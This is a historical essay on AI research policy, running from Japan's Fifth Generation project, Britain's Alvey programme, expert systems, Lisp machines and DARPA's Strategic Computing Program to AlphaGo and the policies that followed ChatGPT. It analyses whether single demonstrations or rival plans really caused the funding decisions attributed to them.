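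The claim that Japan caused ESPRIT, the European Community's program, is weaker. Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London who advised the European Commission, wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation that ICOT had requested, that the Commission created ESPRIT in response to the Tokyo conference. But Keliher, citing evidence given to a House of Lords committee, found that the industry commissioner, Étienne Davignon, had conceived it in 1979 because European companies were losing ground to American and Japanese ones. By late 1980 Davignon's group of twelve large manufacturers had hired consultants to choose the research topics. It submitted its final proposal in May 1982, and the member governments approved the program in February 1984. The conference therefore could not have been the origin of ESPRIT, though it may have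 helped win approval.

### Was the plan good evidence?

A rival's plan shows what it intends to spend, but not whether the money will produce anything. Western governments took the Fifth Generation plan seriously partly because of MITI's record in chips. MITI's joint project of the 1970s had helped Japanese companies win a large share of the world market for memory chips, and in 1978 Fujitsu had announced a 64-kilobit chip. That was good evidence that Japan could organize an industry to make a known product better and more cheaply.

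The Fifth Generation project's hardest problems were in software, where MITI had a poor record. It had abandoned its common programming language in 1972, for example. Treleaven, who admired the project, remembered that Japanese software in 1981 was well behind both American and European work. Comparing the project with the most similar of MITI's earlier ones would have given reason to doubt it.

Foreign observers also overestimated the project's cost. Keliher gives the planned cost as about £700 million over ten years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. That is roughly £150 million at 1983 exchange rates and £240 million at 1992 rates. The higher estimate may have included money that the planners hoped companies would add. The British government committed about as much to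 Alvey over five years as Japan's government spent on the Fifth Generation in eleven, and DARPA spent more than twice as much as Japan. The comparison is rough because the Western programs covered more than AI.

Of the evidence in this history, Japan's plan probably influenced the most governments the fastest. In Kingdon's terms, it supplied an urgent problem and changed the political mood, while people like Clarke, Davignon and Kahn already had proposals. Without Japan, Alvey would probably have been a smaller argument about research council grants, ESPRIT would have gone ahead in some form, and DARPA's computing budget would have grown more slowly.

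### What ICOT built

ICOT began with a workstation designed to run a version of Prolog, and its engineers wrote the workstation's entire operating system in that language. But Prolog, which tries its rules in order and backs up when one fails, had no way to describe many activities happening at once. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a language in which the computer never goes back to try another rule once it has chosen one. This made programs much easier to spread over many processors, but programmers had to write out any search that Prolog would have done automatically. Furukawa called Ueda's design the most important achievement in the project's success. A version of it became KL1, the language of all ICOT's parallel machines.

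In the last stage the engineers developed five parallel computer designs. *What is PIM?*, an ICOT description of these machines, gives a speed of about 250 million inferences a second for a design with 512 processors. That is well inside the target range, but the figure comes from a tiny program that joins two lists, which suits such machines very well. It also appears to be the speed of a single processor, between 300,000 and 600,000 inferences a second, multiplied by 512, which would be accurate only if the processors lost almost no time waiting for one another.

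Furukawa's forecasts, which Kahaner reproduced, imply a lower figure of about 100 million inferences a second, or about 200,000 for each of 512 circuit boards. He expected a large cabinet of processors to reach the upper target, 1 billion, around 2000. So ICOT seems to have met its speed goal, though nearer the bottom of the target range. It took an extra year to improve and evaluate the system.

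Meeting a speed goal did not mean that anyone needed the machine. During the same ten years, makers of ordinary microprocessors repeatedly doubled the speed of their chips, for a far larger market. In 1984 Fuchi predicted that the project's real impact would be on personal computers (Creative Computing, 1984). Cheap desktop machines did transform computing, but they ran on conventional chips.

### What the foreign reviewers said

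In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign scientists to its final conference in Tokyo to evaluate the project. Few of them were neutral. Treleaven had worked briefly at ICOT. Hervé Gallaire had directed a European laboratory that pursued similar research for the computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist, had shared Fuchi's enthusiasm for logic since 1979 and had lectured at the 1981 conference. Keith Clark of Imperial College and Shapiro had designed two of the languages that led ICOT to KL1. Shapiro compared the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room, as one member of the "Logic Programming Mafia" after another stood up to praise the project and ask for ICOT to be extended.

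Their praise therefore deserves somewhat less weight, and their criticisms more. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, wrote that ICOT's special workstations surely had no market, because the latest Prolog software ran about as fast on an ordinary $5,000 workstation that could also do everything else its owner needed. He doubted that ICOT had needed five parallel designs, and urged it to compare its machines with a standard computer that had several processors. ICOT apparently meant to do so, but eleven years after the plan it still had not published a comparison. DARPA's speech researchers, by contrast, had learned from the dispute over Harpy to run rival systems on the same task.

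Gallaire wanted the same sort of test from the user's side. He suggested that ICOT write an ordinary program, such as payroll, and compare the time and cost of building, changing and running it with those of a conventional one. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he considered the scientific success beyond dispute, but he had expected someone to be using the technology by the end and found little sign of it. Even the Japanese manufacturers, which had lent ICOT its engineers and built its hardware as subcontractors, were not directly using the results. He also doubted that more processors could solve every hard problem.

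In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) called the project an "outstanding success". He conceded that an economist would have to call it a total failure for now, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero", but he thought this was the wrong standard for basic research. The results he counted were the scientific work, the training of hundreds of young researchers and the institutions that other countries had founded in response. Treleaven went further and credited the project with Japan's rapid progress in software during the 1980s. That claim is hard to test because Japanese companies had other reasons to invest in software then.

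The evidence that the project succeeded scientifically is stronger. ICOT produced a working family of parallel logic languages, a large operating system written in one of them, and a theorem prover that Gallaire thought went beyond the state of the art. Some programs ran nearly N times faster on N processors than on one, which was not a certain outcome in 1982. Researchers also wrote trial applications in legal reasoning, genetics and chip design.

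The project failed to redirect the computer industry. The New York Times reported that it had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese companies wanted. Fuchi told the paper that people inside and outside Japan were criticizing the project because "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". Treleaven also admitted that some of the forecasts for speech had been too ambitious. Both verdicts are reasonable, but the Western governments had reacted to a commercial threat, so the commercial verdict is the one to use in judging their fears.

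### What Japan did next

MITI offered ICOT's software free to anyone, including foreigners, but few people could use it because most of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. The ministry then funded a two-year follow-on project, from April 1993, to make KL1 run on ordinary Unix computers. The reviewers had asked for something like this. Clark had warned that without a continuation, perhaps under a smaller ICOT, the achievements would have "far less impact than they should". The lobbying that Shapiro described probably helped, though the extension MITI agreed to was short and narrow. ICOT closed in March 1995, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Japanese Threat*, and Kahaner had reported a planned end at about that date.

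MITI continued to pursue ambitious computing research. By the time the reviewers met, it was already starting its next long program, Real World Computing, which put neural networks near the center. Treleaven thought that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the Fifth Generation plan would make the two programs' plans almost identical. The ministry had also kept its goal and changed its method after its software failures of the 1970s. The Fifth Generation's commercial disappointment may have influenced the choice of method, but MITI had made that choice before it received the reviews.

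### Why Britain let the Alvey Programme lapse

The countries that had copied Japan also made decisions before seeing its results. Britain decided what to do about Alvey between 1986 and 1988, while ICOT was still building its prototype.

The program had committed 90% of its government money within 21 months. Industry set up a committee under Sir Austin Bide, of the drug company Glaxo, to plan a successor. In November 1986 the committee proposed a five-year program costing more than £1 billion, with £425 million from the government. Much of the new work would be closer to finished products, and it would involve companies that used computers, such as banks and supermarkets, as well as computer makers.

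This was a sensible answer to a weakness in Alvey, but ministers had accepted Alvey because its research was "pre-competitive", or far enough from the market that rivals could share it. Bide was asking them to pay for the stage they believed companies should fund themselves. Kenneth Clarke, the new minister responsible, repeated that belief at the Alvey conference in July 1987 and declined to announce a decision. The following month, GEC abandoned several of its Alvey chip projects, citing the uncertainty.

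Other things had changed since 1983. An election in June 1987 had delayed any decision and led to the replacement of Geoffrey Pattie, the minister who had called for a successor. Relations between the government and GEC had almost completely broken down, so Thatcher no longer listened to Weinstock. Ministers were also under pressure to pay for European research, including ESPRIT, which Thatcher held up for months in a quarrel over the cost of the Community's farm subsidies. One civil servant told Keliher that her opposition had nothing to do with the research itself. Europe's governments settled on a smaller budget, and ESPRIT continued.

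Alvey's record could not settle the argument, because its founders had never defined success. The committee's stated aim was to mobilize Britain's technical strengths to improve its position in world markets, but it gave no figures. Brian Oakley, the program's director, even warned in 1987 against treating a successful program as a reason for more government support, saying it was "rather the reverse in some ways".

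Alvey ended in 1988 and the government did not adopt Bide's plan. A cheaper scheme called Link, which covered many sciences and took its public money from existing research budgets, supported some joint work between companies and universities. Georghiou, who had spent seven years evaluating Alvey with colleagues from Manchester and Sussex, reported that it had largely met its technical objectives and built a large community of researchers. One of its projects had been a step toward the mobile telephone service that became Vodafone. But few firms were willing or able to exploit the results, and one project had to use British hardware that somebody compared to a Trabant, likening the American alternative to a Ferrari. GEC, Plessey and the other leading participants were losing ground anyway. Newspapers reported the evaluators' gloomy conclusion in May 1991, three years after the program had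 ended.

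## Results in use: expert systems and the Strategic Computing Program

The Alvey evaluators found few British firms exploiting what the program had produced, but American companies had been using expert systems, a product of AI research, since about 1980. DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, launched partly in answer to Japan, was trying to use AI in a cockpit, a naval command center and a driverless vehicle. By the late 1980s, people could judge AI by how it performed in use.

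From 1987, customers and investors abandoned the makers of specialized AI computers. A new director of DARPA's computing office arrived the same year and turned against AI. Sales and federal budgets moved in opposite directions, though histories often treat the two changes as a single collapse.

### How an expert system works

An expert system applies rules that programmers collect from human specialists, usually by interviewing them. By the mid-1980s industry was using several hundred of them, for jobs from canning soup to planting crops, according to an exhibit of the time at the Computer History Museum. A very small one for a garage might have two rules:

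1. If the engine will not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is dead.
2. If the battery is dead and is more than five years old, then replace the battery.

Suppose a mechanic asks whether to replace the battery. Rule 2 leads to that conclusion, so the program checks the rule's conditions. To determine whether the battery is dead, it uses rule 1 and asks the mechanic about the engine and the headlights. If both answers fit, it asks how old the battery is and then gives its advice. Prolog worked backward from the question about Ann's grandchildren in the same way. Other systems start from the facts and apply every rule that fits until nothing new follows.

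Rules of thumb are seldom certain, so some systems gave each rule a certainty rating. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, multiplied these ratings along a chain of rules. If the first rule had a certainty of 0.8 and the second 0.9, the resulting advice had a certainty of 0.72. If a separate rule supported the same advice at 0.5, the certainty rose by half the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.86.

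The part of the program that applies the rules contains no information about cars. MYCIN's builders kept this part separate from the medical rules, so they could remove those rules and have a general tool, called a shell. Throughout the 1980s, start-ups sold shells and similar tools to customers who were supposed to supply their own rules.

The program in the garage example would also fail if a driver had left the lights on overnight. It would recommend replacing a sound six-year-old battery, because nobody wrote a rule about lights. John McCarthy gave a more alarming example in the 1980s. MYCIN had no rule to account for patients dying during treatment, so for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would deal with the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of fluid loss by then.

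McCarthy called expert systems brittle. According to the National Research Council, he argued that a small advance in knowledge or change in practice could make one obsolete or too narrow to use. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called expert systems the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research. It also found "several serious weaknesses" that would take fundamental breakthroughs to overcome.

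### What XCON saved and what it cost to keep

The most famous commercial system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon began in 1978 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's computers as long lists of parts. XCON checked that the list was complete, added whatever was missing and worked out where each part went. Technicians had done this by hand, and their mistakes caused delays and forced DEC to supply replacement parts for free.

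By the late 1980s DEC estimated that XCON saved it more than $40 million a year, net. Other published estimates were nearer $25 million. DEC was not a neutral judge, because it also sold computers and software for building expert systems. But it kept paying for XCON for years, which is better evidence of XCON's value than the estimate.

XCON was also expensive to maintain. It began with about 750 rules. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 and that about half of them changed every year, mostly because DEC kept bringing out new products. The growth in rules raised the number of pairs that could interfere with each other from about 280,000 to 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but a programmer changing one rule has to know which ones do. The three reported that XCON still performed well but was getting harder to change, and DEC was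 rewriting it in a more structured language.

DEC kept a brittle program useful by employing a permanent team to repair it. The program saved the company tens of millions of dollars, so DEC could afford the team, but smaller projects could not afford one. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advised that the quick style of programming common in AI laboratories suited applications with a small body of knowledge that seldom changed. Few businesses go long without changing, so that advice ruled out many of the customers the start-ups hoped to win.

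### Where the early systems went

The most useful study of how long these programs lasted is *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill started from a catalog of commercial applications from 1987, traced an important subset of them by telephone, and recorded what had happened to each by 1992. About a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

The reasons were a surprise. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain why so many systems had short lives. Gill found that the most significant causes were managerial:

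- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep the people who had built it;
- the project stalled between development and routine maintenance;
- the company's priorities shifted.

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder et al., 2002) describes a product-packaging system that fits this pattern. Despite its clear benefits, the system fell into disuse and the group went back to its old way of working.

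Gill's managerial and technical causes partly overlap. If a program stops being useful when its author leaves, that is a staffing problem, but it is also a technical one, because only the author could safely change the program. Conventional software has the same problem to some degree, so it is hard to say whether one-third is a poor survival rate for expert systems without knowing how many ordinary business programs from the mid-1980s were still running in 1992.

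Gill's method was still much better than counting success stories. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. But that count came from publications, and people rarely write articles about programs they have stopped using. Gill wanted to learn whether anyone was still running the programs in 1992, which an article from 1988 cannot show.

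The expert systems market was far smaller than investors had expected. According to Gill, forecasters had predicted $4 billion, and the true figure was about a tenth of that. A trade newsletter, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), shows a similar gap on a smaller scale. Its editor had expected American companies to buy 7,000 mid-priced tools in 1989, but they bought about 4,500. He had also expected vendors to sell 400 tools for mainframes, the large computers that ran most corporate data processing, but they sold about 237.

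Even so, those sales were growing. Revenue from the mid-priced tools rose from $23.5 million to about $30 million in 1989, and revenue from mainframe tools doubled to $22 million. The editor, who admitted that his method was "less than scientific", thought the market was in its best shape in three years. He said the companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident, while many of the vendors had gone out of business or were struggling to survive. The vendors in the worst trouble had tied themselves to one kind of computer.

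### The rise and fall of the Lisp machine

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy had designed in the late 1950s. Lisp stores everything, including the program itself, as lists that can grow while the program runs. This suited AI, but Lisp programs used a lot of memory and ran slowly on ordinary computers.

The PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, could give a Lisp program only about 262,000 memory locations, because its addresses were 18 bits long (2^18 = 262,144). Large expert systems needed far more. In the 1970s Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight at MIT's AI Laboratory built a computer designed for Lisp and for a single user. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reproduces Knight's comparison of the two machines, in which a short program for calculating factorials took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the Lisp machine.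 The new machine also had a mouse and windows, which hardly any other computer then offered.

In 1980 people from the laboratory founded two rival companies to sell it, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics. Texas Instruments and Xerox followed. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, puts the market at $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58% of it. Then it fell apart:

- **April 1987:** Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy, after investors had put about $40 million into it.
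- **1989:** Xerox closed the company it had set up the year before to sell its Lisp products.
- **Early 1991:** Texas Instruments discontinued its Lisp computers.
- **January 1993:** Symbolics filed for bankruptcy.

Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, according to Graylin and colleagues. Income from services such as training and consulting doubled to $25.5 million, but the increase made up for less than a third of the drop in product sales. By May 1988 the company had lost money for six quarters in a row, Glenn Zorpette reported in a newspaper for electrical engineers (reposted online by Horton, 1988).

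The main cause of the Lisp machine's decline was cheaper general-purpose computers, above all Sun Microsystems workstations. Zorpette wrote that the best Lisp machines still ran Lisp faster but cost more than $50,000, while workstations were far cheaper. Software companies had also produced good versions of Lisp for ordinary computers. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. The company then had to sell three and a half machines to earn what one had brought in before, and by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. In Tokyo, ICOT's Prolog workstations, which also used special-purpose chips, lost their advantage to a $5,000 computer.

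The fall in Symbolics' sales therefore reflects the price of hardware more than demand for AI. Sun told the Cutter newsletter that it got about 5% of its revenue from the AI market. On Sun's sales of roughly $1.8 billion in fiscal 1989, that would be about $90 million, more than Symbolics' total income the year before. Sun may have defined the AI market broadly, but much of the spending had clearly moved to another supplier.

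Price was not the only problem. Phillips found that the hype had led companies to buy Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them. A consultant at Arthur D. Little told Zorpette that AI was "clearly not the broadly based technology people thought it was", and that users needed much more training than anyone had expected. The leading expert-system software companies, which did not make computers, also lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988. Their expensive Lisp tools did not connect easily to the mainframes where customers kept their data. Investors rightly concluded that they had overestimated the market and backed the wrong products. According to Phillips, most financiers also avoided firms labelled "artificial intelligence" in the early 1990s, while companies selling similar techniques under other names did well. One of them, Trilogy, began with the idea of a more general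 XCON for sales departments.

The government's role in the slump is harder to settle. The National Research Council says the Lisp machine market was clearly tied to Strategic Computing. This is more plausible than the explanation from Graylin and colleagues, since many of the program's contractors used the machines. Graylin and colleagues link part of Symbolics' decline to the end of the "Star Wars" missile defense program, which had paid for expert systems on Symbolics machines, but that program spent more than $3 billion a year through the late 1980s and lasted until 1993.

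### Three machines for the armed forces

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted Strategic Computing to fund basic technology such as faster chips, speech recognition and machine vision. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for anything so vague. According to the Good Science Project, whose account relies heavily on Roland and Shiman's history, Cooper organized the plan around three military systems with dates and milestones. Kahn thought it was foolish to promise particular machines before anyone had done the research, but he gave way.

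The Navy battle management project went best. In 1985 DARPA's team began installing computers next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, fed them the same live data as the headquarters, and had naval officers try the software and criticize it. The first expert system arrived in June 1986. By 1987 the system could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had taken staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it to help monitor its ships. A second version, for use aboard ship, went on a six-month cruise, though it could not yet keep up with events.

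The Pilot's Associate was meant to advise a fighter pilot, using five expert systems that covered the aircraft's condition, the situation outside, tactics, the mission plan and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed's version worked through a simulated flight, in which it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission when conditions changed. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes of work. DARPA had expected this and was counting on faster computers, which did arrive.

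Other problems proved harder than speed. The five systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, so Lockheed's engineers had to invent a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do. The software also could not recognize certain enemy maneuvers or predict where they would lead. After the March 1988 demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have the system in aircraft within three years. A second demonstration, in November 1989, also succeeded, but by about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach the cockpit. Two Air Force officers who ran the project wrote that year that it "often needed nonexistent technology".

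The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the most ambitious of the three. The Army was supposed to want a scout that could drive itself more than thirty miles across country at up to forty miles an hour. DARPA estimated that this would need a computer at least 250 times as fast as those available. When DARPA's managers asked vision researchers for realistic goals, one manager, Clinton Kelly, thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

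Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract and at first met its targets. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for 1,000 meters in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. By the end of 1986 it could travel at 20 kilometers an hour on a 10-kilometer track with some obstacles. But its vision software behaved differently from day to day as the light and shadows changed. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a parking lot. The engineers sometimes spent six months preparing for a single demonstration, which left little time to try new ideas from the laboratories.

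In November 1987, DARPA officials and researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it. The Army still had no requirement for a robot scout, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

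The National Research Council says that contractors had difficulty meeting the program's high-profile milestones. The vehicle passed its early tests but fell short of its final goals. Like Harpy, the 1976 speech system, it lacked a customer, and good test scores did not protect it. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, whereas the Navy wanted its system and helped build it.

The research on driving survived at Carnegie Mellon, which had been building its own test vehicles since 1986 for about $1.2 million. Its researchers had no yearly demonstrations to prepare for, so they could test methods that were slow but promising. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, published a neural network that learned to steer from example images of roads. In 1995 one of his later systems steered a van from Washington to San Diego, doing 98% of the driving itself. Driverless vehicles were still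 decades away in 1987, as a DARPA official could reasonably have concluded from that year's reviews, but the research that made them possible was already under way in another part of the same program.

### Jack Schwartz and the next wave

Kahn left DARPA in 1985. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office. Pamela McCorduck writes in her history of AI that he cut AI funding deeply.

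Schwartz's first reason was that he saw expert systems as clever programming, which was useful in places but did not bring anyone closer to a general theory of intelligence. His second reason was strategic. DARPA's budget was small beside the computer industry's, so he thought the agency should act like a surfer, waiting for a strong wave to ride rather than paddling in flat water. He thought the next wave was parallel computing, not AI, and put the office's support behind machines that linked many processors.

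XCON fits the first reason well. It was useful because it stored thousands of facts about DEC's products, and its success gave DEC an excellent reason to maintain it but gave DARPA little reason to expect a breakthrough. The surfing argument, that an agency should back fields that already have momentum, is weaker, because DARPA created AI laboratories in the 1960s, when the field had hardly any. Parallel computing was also a risky choice. Thinking Machines, one of the best-known companies in the field, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, according to Phillips, although computers with many processors later became standard.

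He had doubts before he took the job and had circulated a paper called *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence* in 1986, so the vehicle's troubles in 1987 could only have confirmed them. McCorduck's account also needs some care, because she had written *The Fifth Generation* with Edward Feigenbaum, the leading champion of expert systems, and was close to the people who lost money.

Schwartz did not control all of DARPA. In the year he arrived, Jasper Lupo's office began the study that led to new spending on neural networks, a kind of AI that the agency had neglected for twenty years. This new spending began while another part of DARPA was cutting AI.

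### What the federal figures show

The National Research Council reprints federal AI figures from 1984 to 1988. The table rearranges them to separate Strategic Computing from everything else.

| Federal spending on AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, DARPA | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Basic research, other agencies | 22.5 | 29.0 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 50.0 |
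| Applied research, Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 63.0 | 116.0 | 92.0 | 115.0 |
| Applied research, everything else | 12.5 | 31.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252.0 | 257.0 | 274.0 |

Federal spending on AI grew to more than two and a half times its 1984 level in these years, while consumer prices rose by only about 14%. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by $8 million, or 18%, in 1988, but its applied spending rose by more, so its total AI budget grew from $179.5 million to $187 million. Civilian agencies added $8.5 million for basic research, about as much as DARPA had cut.

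A university laboratory that depended on DARPA would still have felt the change. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defense companies. A professor whose basic research grant shrank could not easily replace it with a share of a fighter-cockpit contract. This explains how researchers could remember an AI winter in a year when total funding reached a record.

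The figures also help to separate the effects of government decisions from those of the market. Strategic Computing's AI spending fell by a fifth in 1987, and Symbolics' product sales fell by about the same proportion in its fiscal year. The two drops may be connected. In 1988, however, the program's spending recovered almost completely while Symbolics' sales fell by another third. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt before Schwartz had made any decisions. So his cuts cannot have caused the crash in Lisp machines, which began before he arrived.

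It is more likely that failures in the market influenced government funding. The National Research Council says that these failures, doubts about expert systems and missed milestones all contributed to a shift in high-performance computing away from AI and toward "grand challenges" such as modeling the weather. It does not cite a memorandum or budget document in which an official gives the market as a reason.

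The table ends with federal fiscal year 1988, which began in October 1987, soon after Schwartz arrived. DARPA had planned most of that year's spending before then. If he cut AI as deeply as McCorduck says, most of the effect would have come in 1989 and later.

The evidence for the following years is patchier, but it suggests that funding for basic AI research fell. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 set up a multi-agency program for faster computers and networks, which was soon spending more than $600 million a year. AI was at most a small part of this. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. DARPA also had an applied program, Intelligent Systems and Software, with a budget of about $60 million in 1995, but it covered general software tools as well as AI. These sums are not directly comparable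 with the $187 million of 1988, because by the 1990s DARPA had spread its AI work among programs with other names.

The fall in basic research came after one of AI's best results in use. In 1990 and 1991 the American military used an AI scheduling program called DART to help plan the transport of troops and supplies to the Persian Gulf. Phillips reports that Ascent Technology, a small company founded by members of MIT's AI Laboratory, wrote it in ten weeks. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART alone had justified everything the agency had ever invested in AI. The remark appears in a 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, which had an interest in repeating it. DARPA's information sciences budget continued to shrink for at least two more years.

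## Public demonstrations and incidents, from AlphaGo to 2026

The Persian Gulf scheduling program was useful in the war but did not help DARPA's AI budget. Twenty-five years later, the Go program AlphaGo attracted far more public money. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced a large fund for AI.

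Since then, governments and journalists have credited each of several policies to a single public event, either a demonstration of what AI could do or an incident in which it did harm. The dates often show that the policy was already under way before the event.

### A game of Go and a trillion won

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess, so Go has roughly 350 million times as many sequences of ten moves. Alpha-beta pruning and faster computers had not brought Go programs close to the level of the best players. AlphaGo kept its search small by using one neural network to suggest a few promising moves and another to estimate who was winning without playing the game out. DeepMind trained the program on human games and then on games it played against itself.

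On March 17, two days after the match ended, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest 1 trillion won (about US$860 million) in AI by 2020. Spread over five years, this was roughly 1% of the government's annual research spending.

Park named the match as the reason, saying that Koreans were lucky to have "learned the importance of AI before it is too late", according to the Behind the Black blog post *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, which quotes a report in the journal Nature. But the government announced the five-year program two days after the match, so it must have begun planning earlier. Nature could not establish whether the money was new or had already been set aside for AI. According to Gizmodo, the main project, a research center with money from Samsung, LG and other companies, was reportedly in development before the match. The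 government had also funded Exobrain, a question-answering program, since 2013.

The match probably brought the announcement forward and made it bigger. NZ Herald quoted Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, as saying that officials had given AI little attention before the match and that investing in it had since become a "popular government catchphrase". A year later, Korea Exposé reported that the government had overhauled its research strategy around the slogan "Fourth Industrial Revolution". In one survey, 90% of Korean companies knew little or nothing about what the slogan meant.

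AlphaGo's victory was excellent evidence that neural networks could master a problem too large for search. The match did not test Korean research, so it was poor evidence for South Korean newspapers' conclusion that the country was falling behind. Nor did it show whether the money should go to companies or universities, and some academics soon complained that industry was getting too much of it. Still, the commitment outlasted Park, whom the constitutional court removed from office in March 2017. Her successor's government announced a larger AI research plan, of 2.2 trillion won, in 2018.

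### Did AlphaGo cause China's plan?

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months earlier, AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. In his book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee calls the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) described the match similarly, citing the New York Times.

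AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie in May 2017 could have influenced how China's government presented its national AI plan, but not the decision to write one. According to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), the central authorities had approved the drafting of the plan by July 2016, about ten months before the match. The drafters built on research that Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had already led. A translation of the State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) gives July 8 as the date of completion, which left six weeks between the match and a finished plan that covered research, industry, education, law and defense. These dates don't fit the comparison with Sputnik, which led the United States to found DARPA four months after the launch.

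The earlier match against Lee Sedol is more likely to have prompted the drafting because it came about four months before the approval. The Diplomat reports that Chinese leaders took an intense interest in the match and saw it as another sign of an American lead in disruptive technology, although DeepMind's researchers worked in London. The Obama administration's 2016 AI reports were a similar sign, but the main ones appeared in October, too late to prompt the drafting though in time to influence the text.

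Even so, China's State Council had already listed AI among the fields in its "Internet Plus" policy for modernizing industry in July 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. The first part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a brief by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, is headed "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". Chinese ministries write long-term plans for many technologies, and AI would probably have received one without AlphaGo. The match may have made the plan more ambitious and a higher priority for China's leaders. As with Western reactions to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a rival's apparent lead was most useful to people who already had a proposal.

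### What ChatGPT changed in 2023

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI had been selling access to a similar language model since 2020, and specialists knew roughly what such models could do, but ChatGPT let anyone try one for free. Within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Politicians and their staff could now judge the technology for themselves.

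Three large policies of 2023 are often described as responses to ChatGPT. All of them had earlier roots.

| Policy | Work under way before ChatGPT | Decision after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce on foundation models (the large models behind chatbots) | National AI strategy, 2021; policy paper on regulation, July 2022 | £100 million, April 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Risk-management framework that Congress ordered in a law of January 2021; White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", October 2022 | Signed October 30, 2023 |
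| Rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act | Commission's proposal for the act, April 2021; member states' drafts on general-purpose AI, from November 2021 | Parliament's version, June 2023; final agreement, December 2023 |

Britain's taskforce owed the most to ChatGPT, because earlier British papers had not proposed anything like it. In April ministers wanted it mainly to give Britain its own capability in the new models, but by the autumn it was studying their dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Between April and the autumn, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the leading companies. The experts' warnings influenced how Sunak responded to ChatGPT.

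Bruce Reed, President Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press what had influenced Biden's thinking on AI. Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard a cloned voice, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, which gave him more to worry about. Biden's executive order on AI drew heavily on work that officials had been doing for years, so these experiences explain why it was urgent and reached the president better than they explain its contents. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

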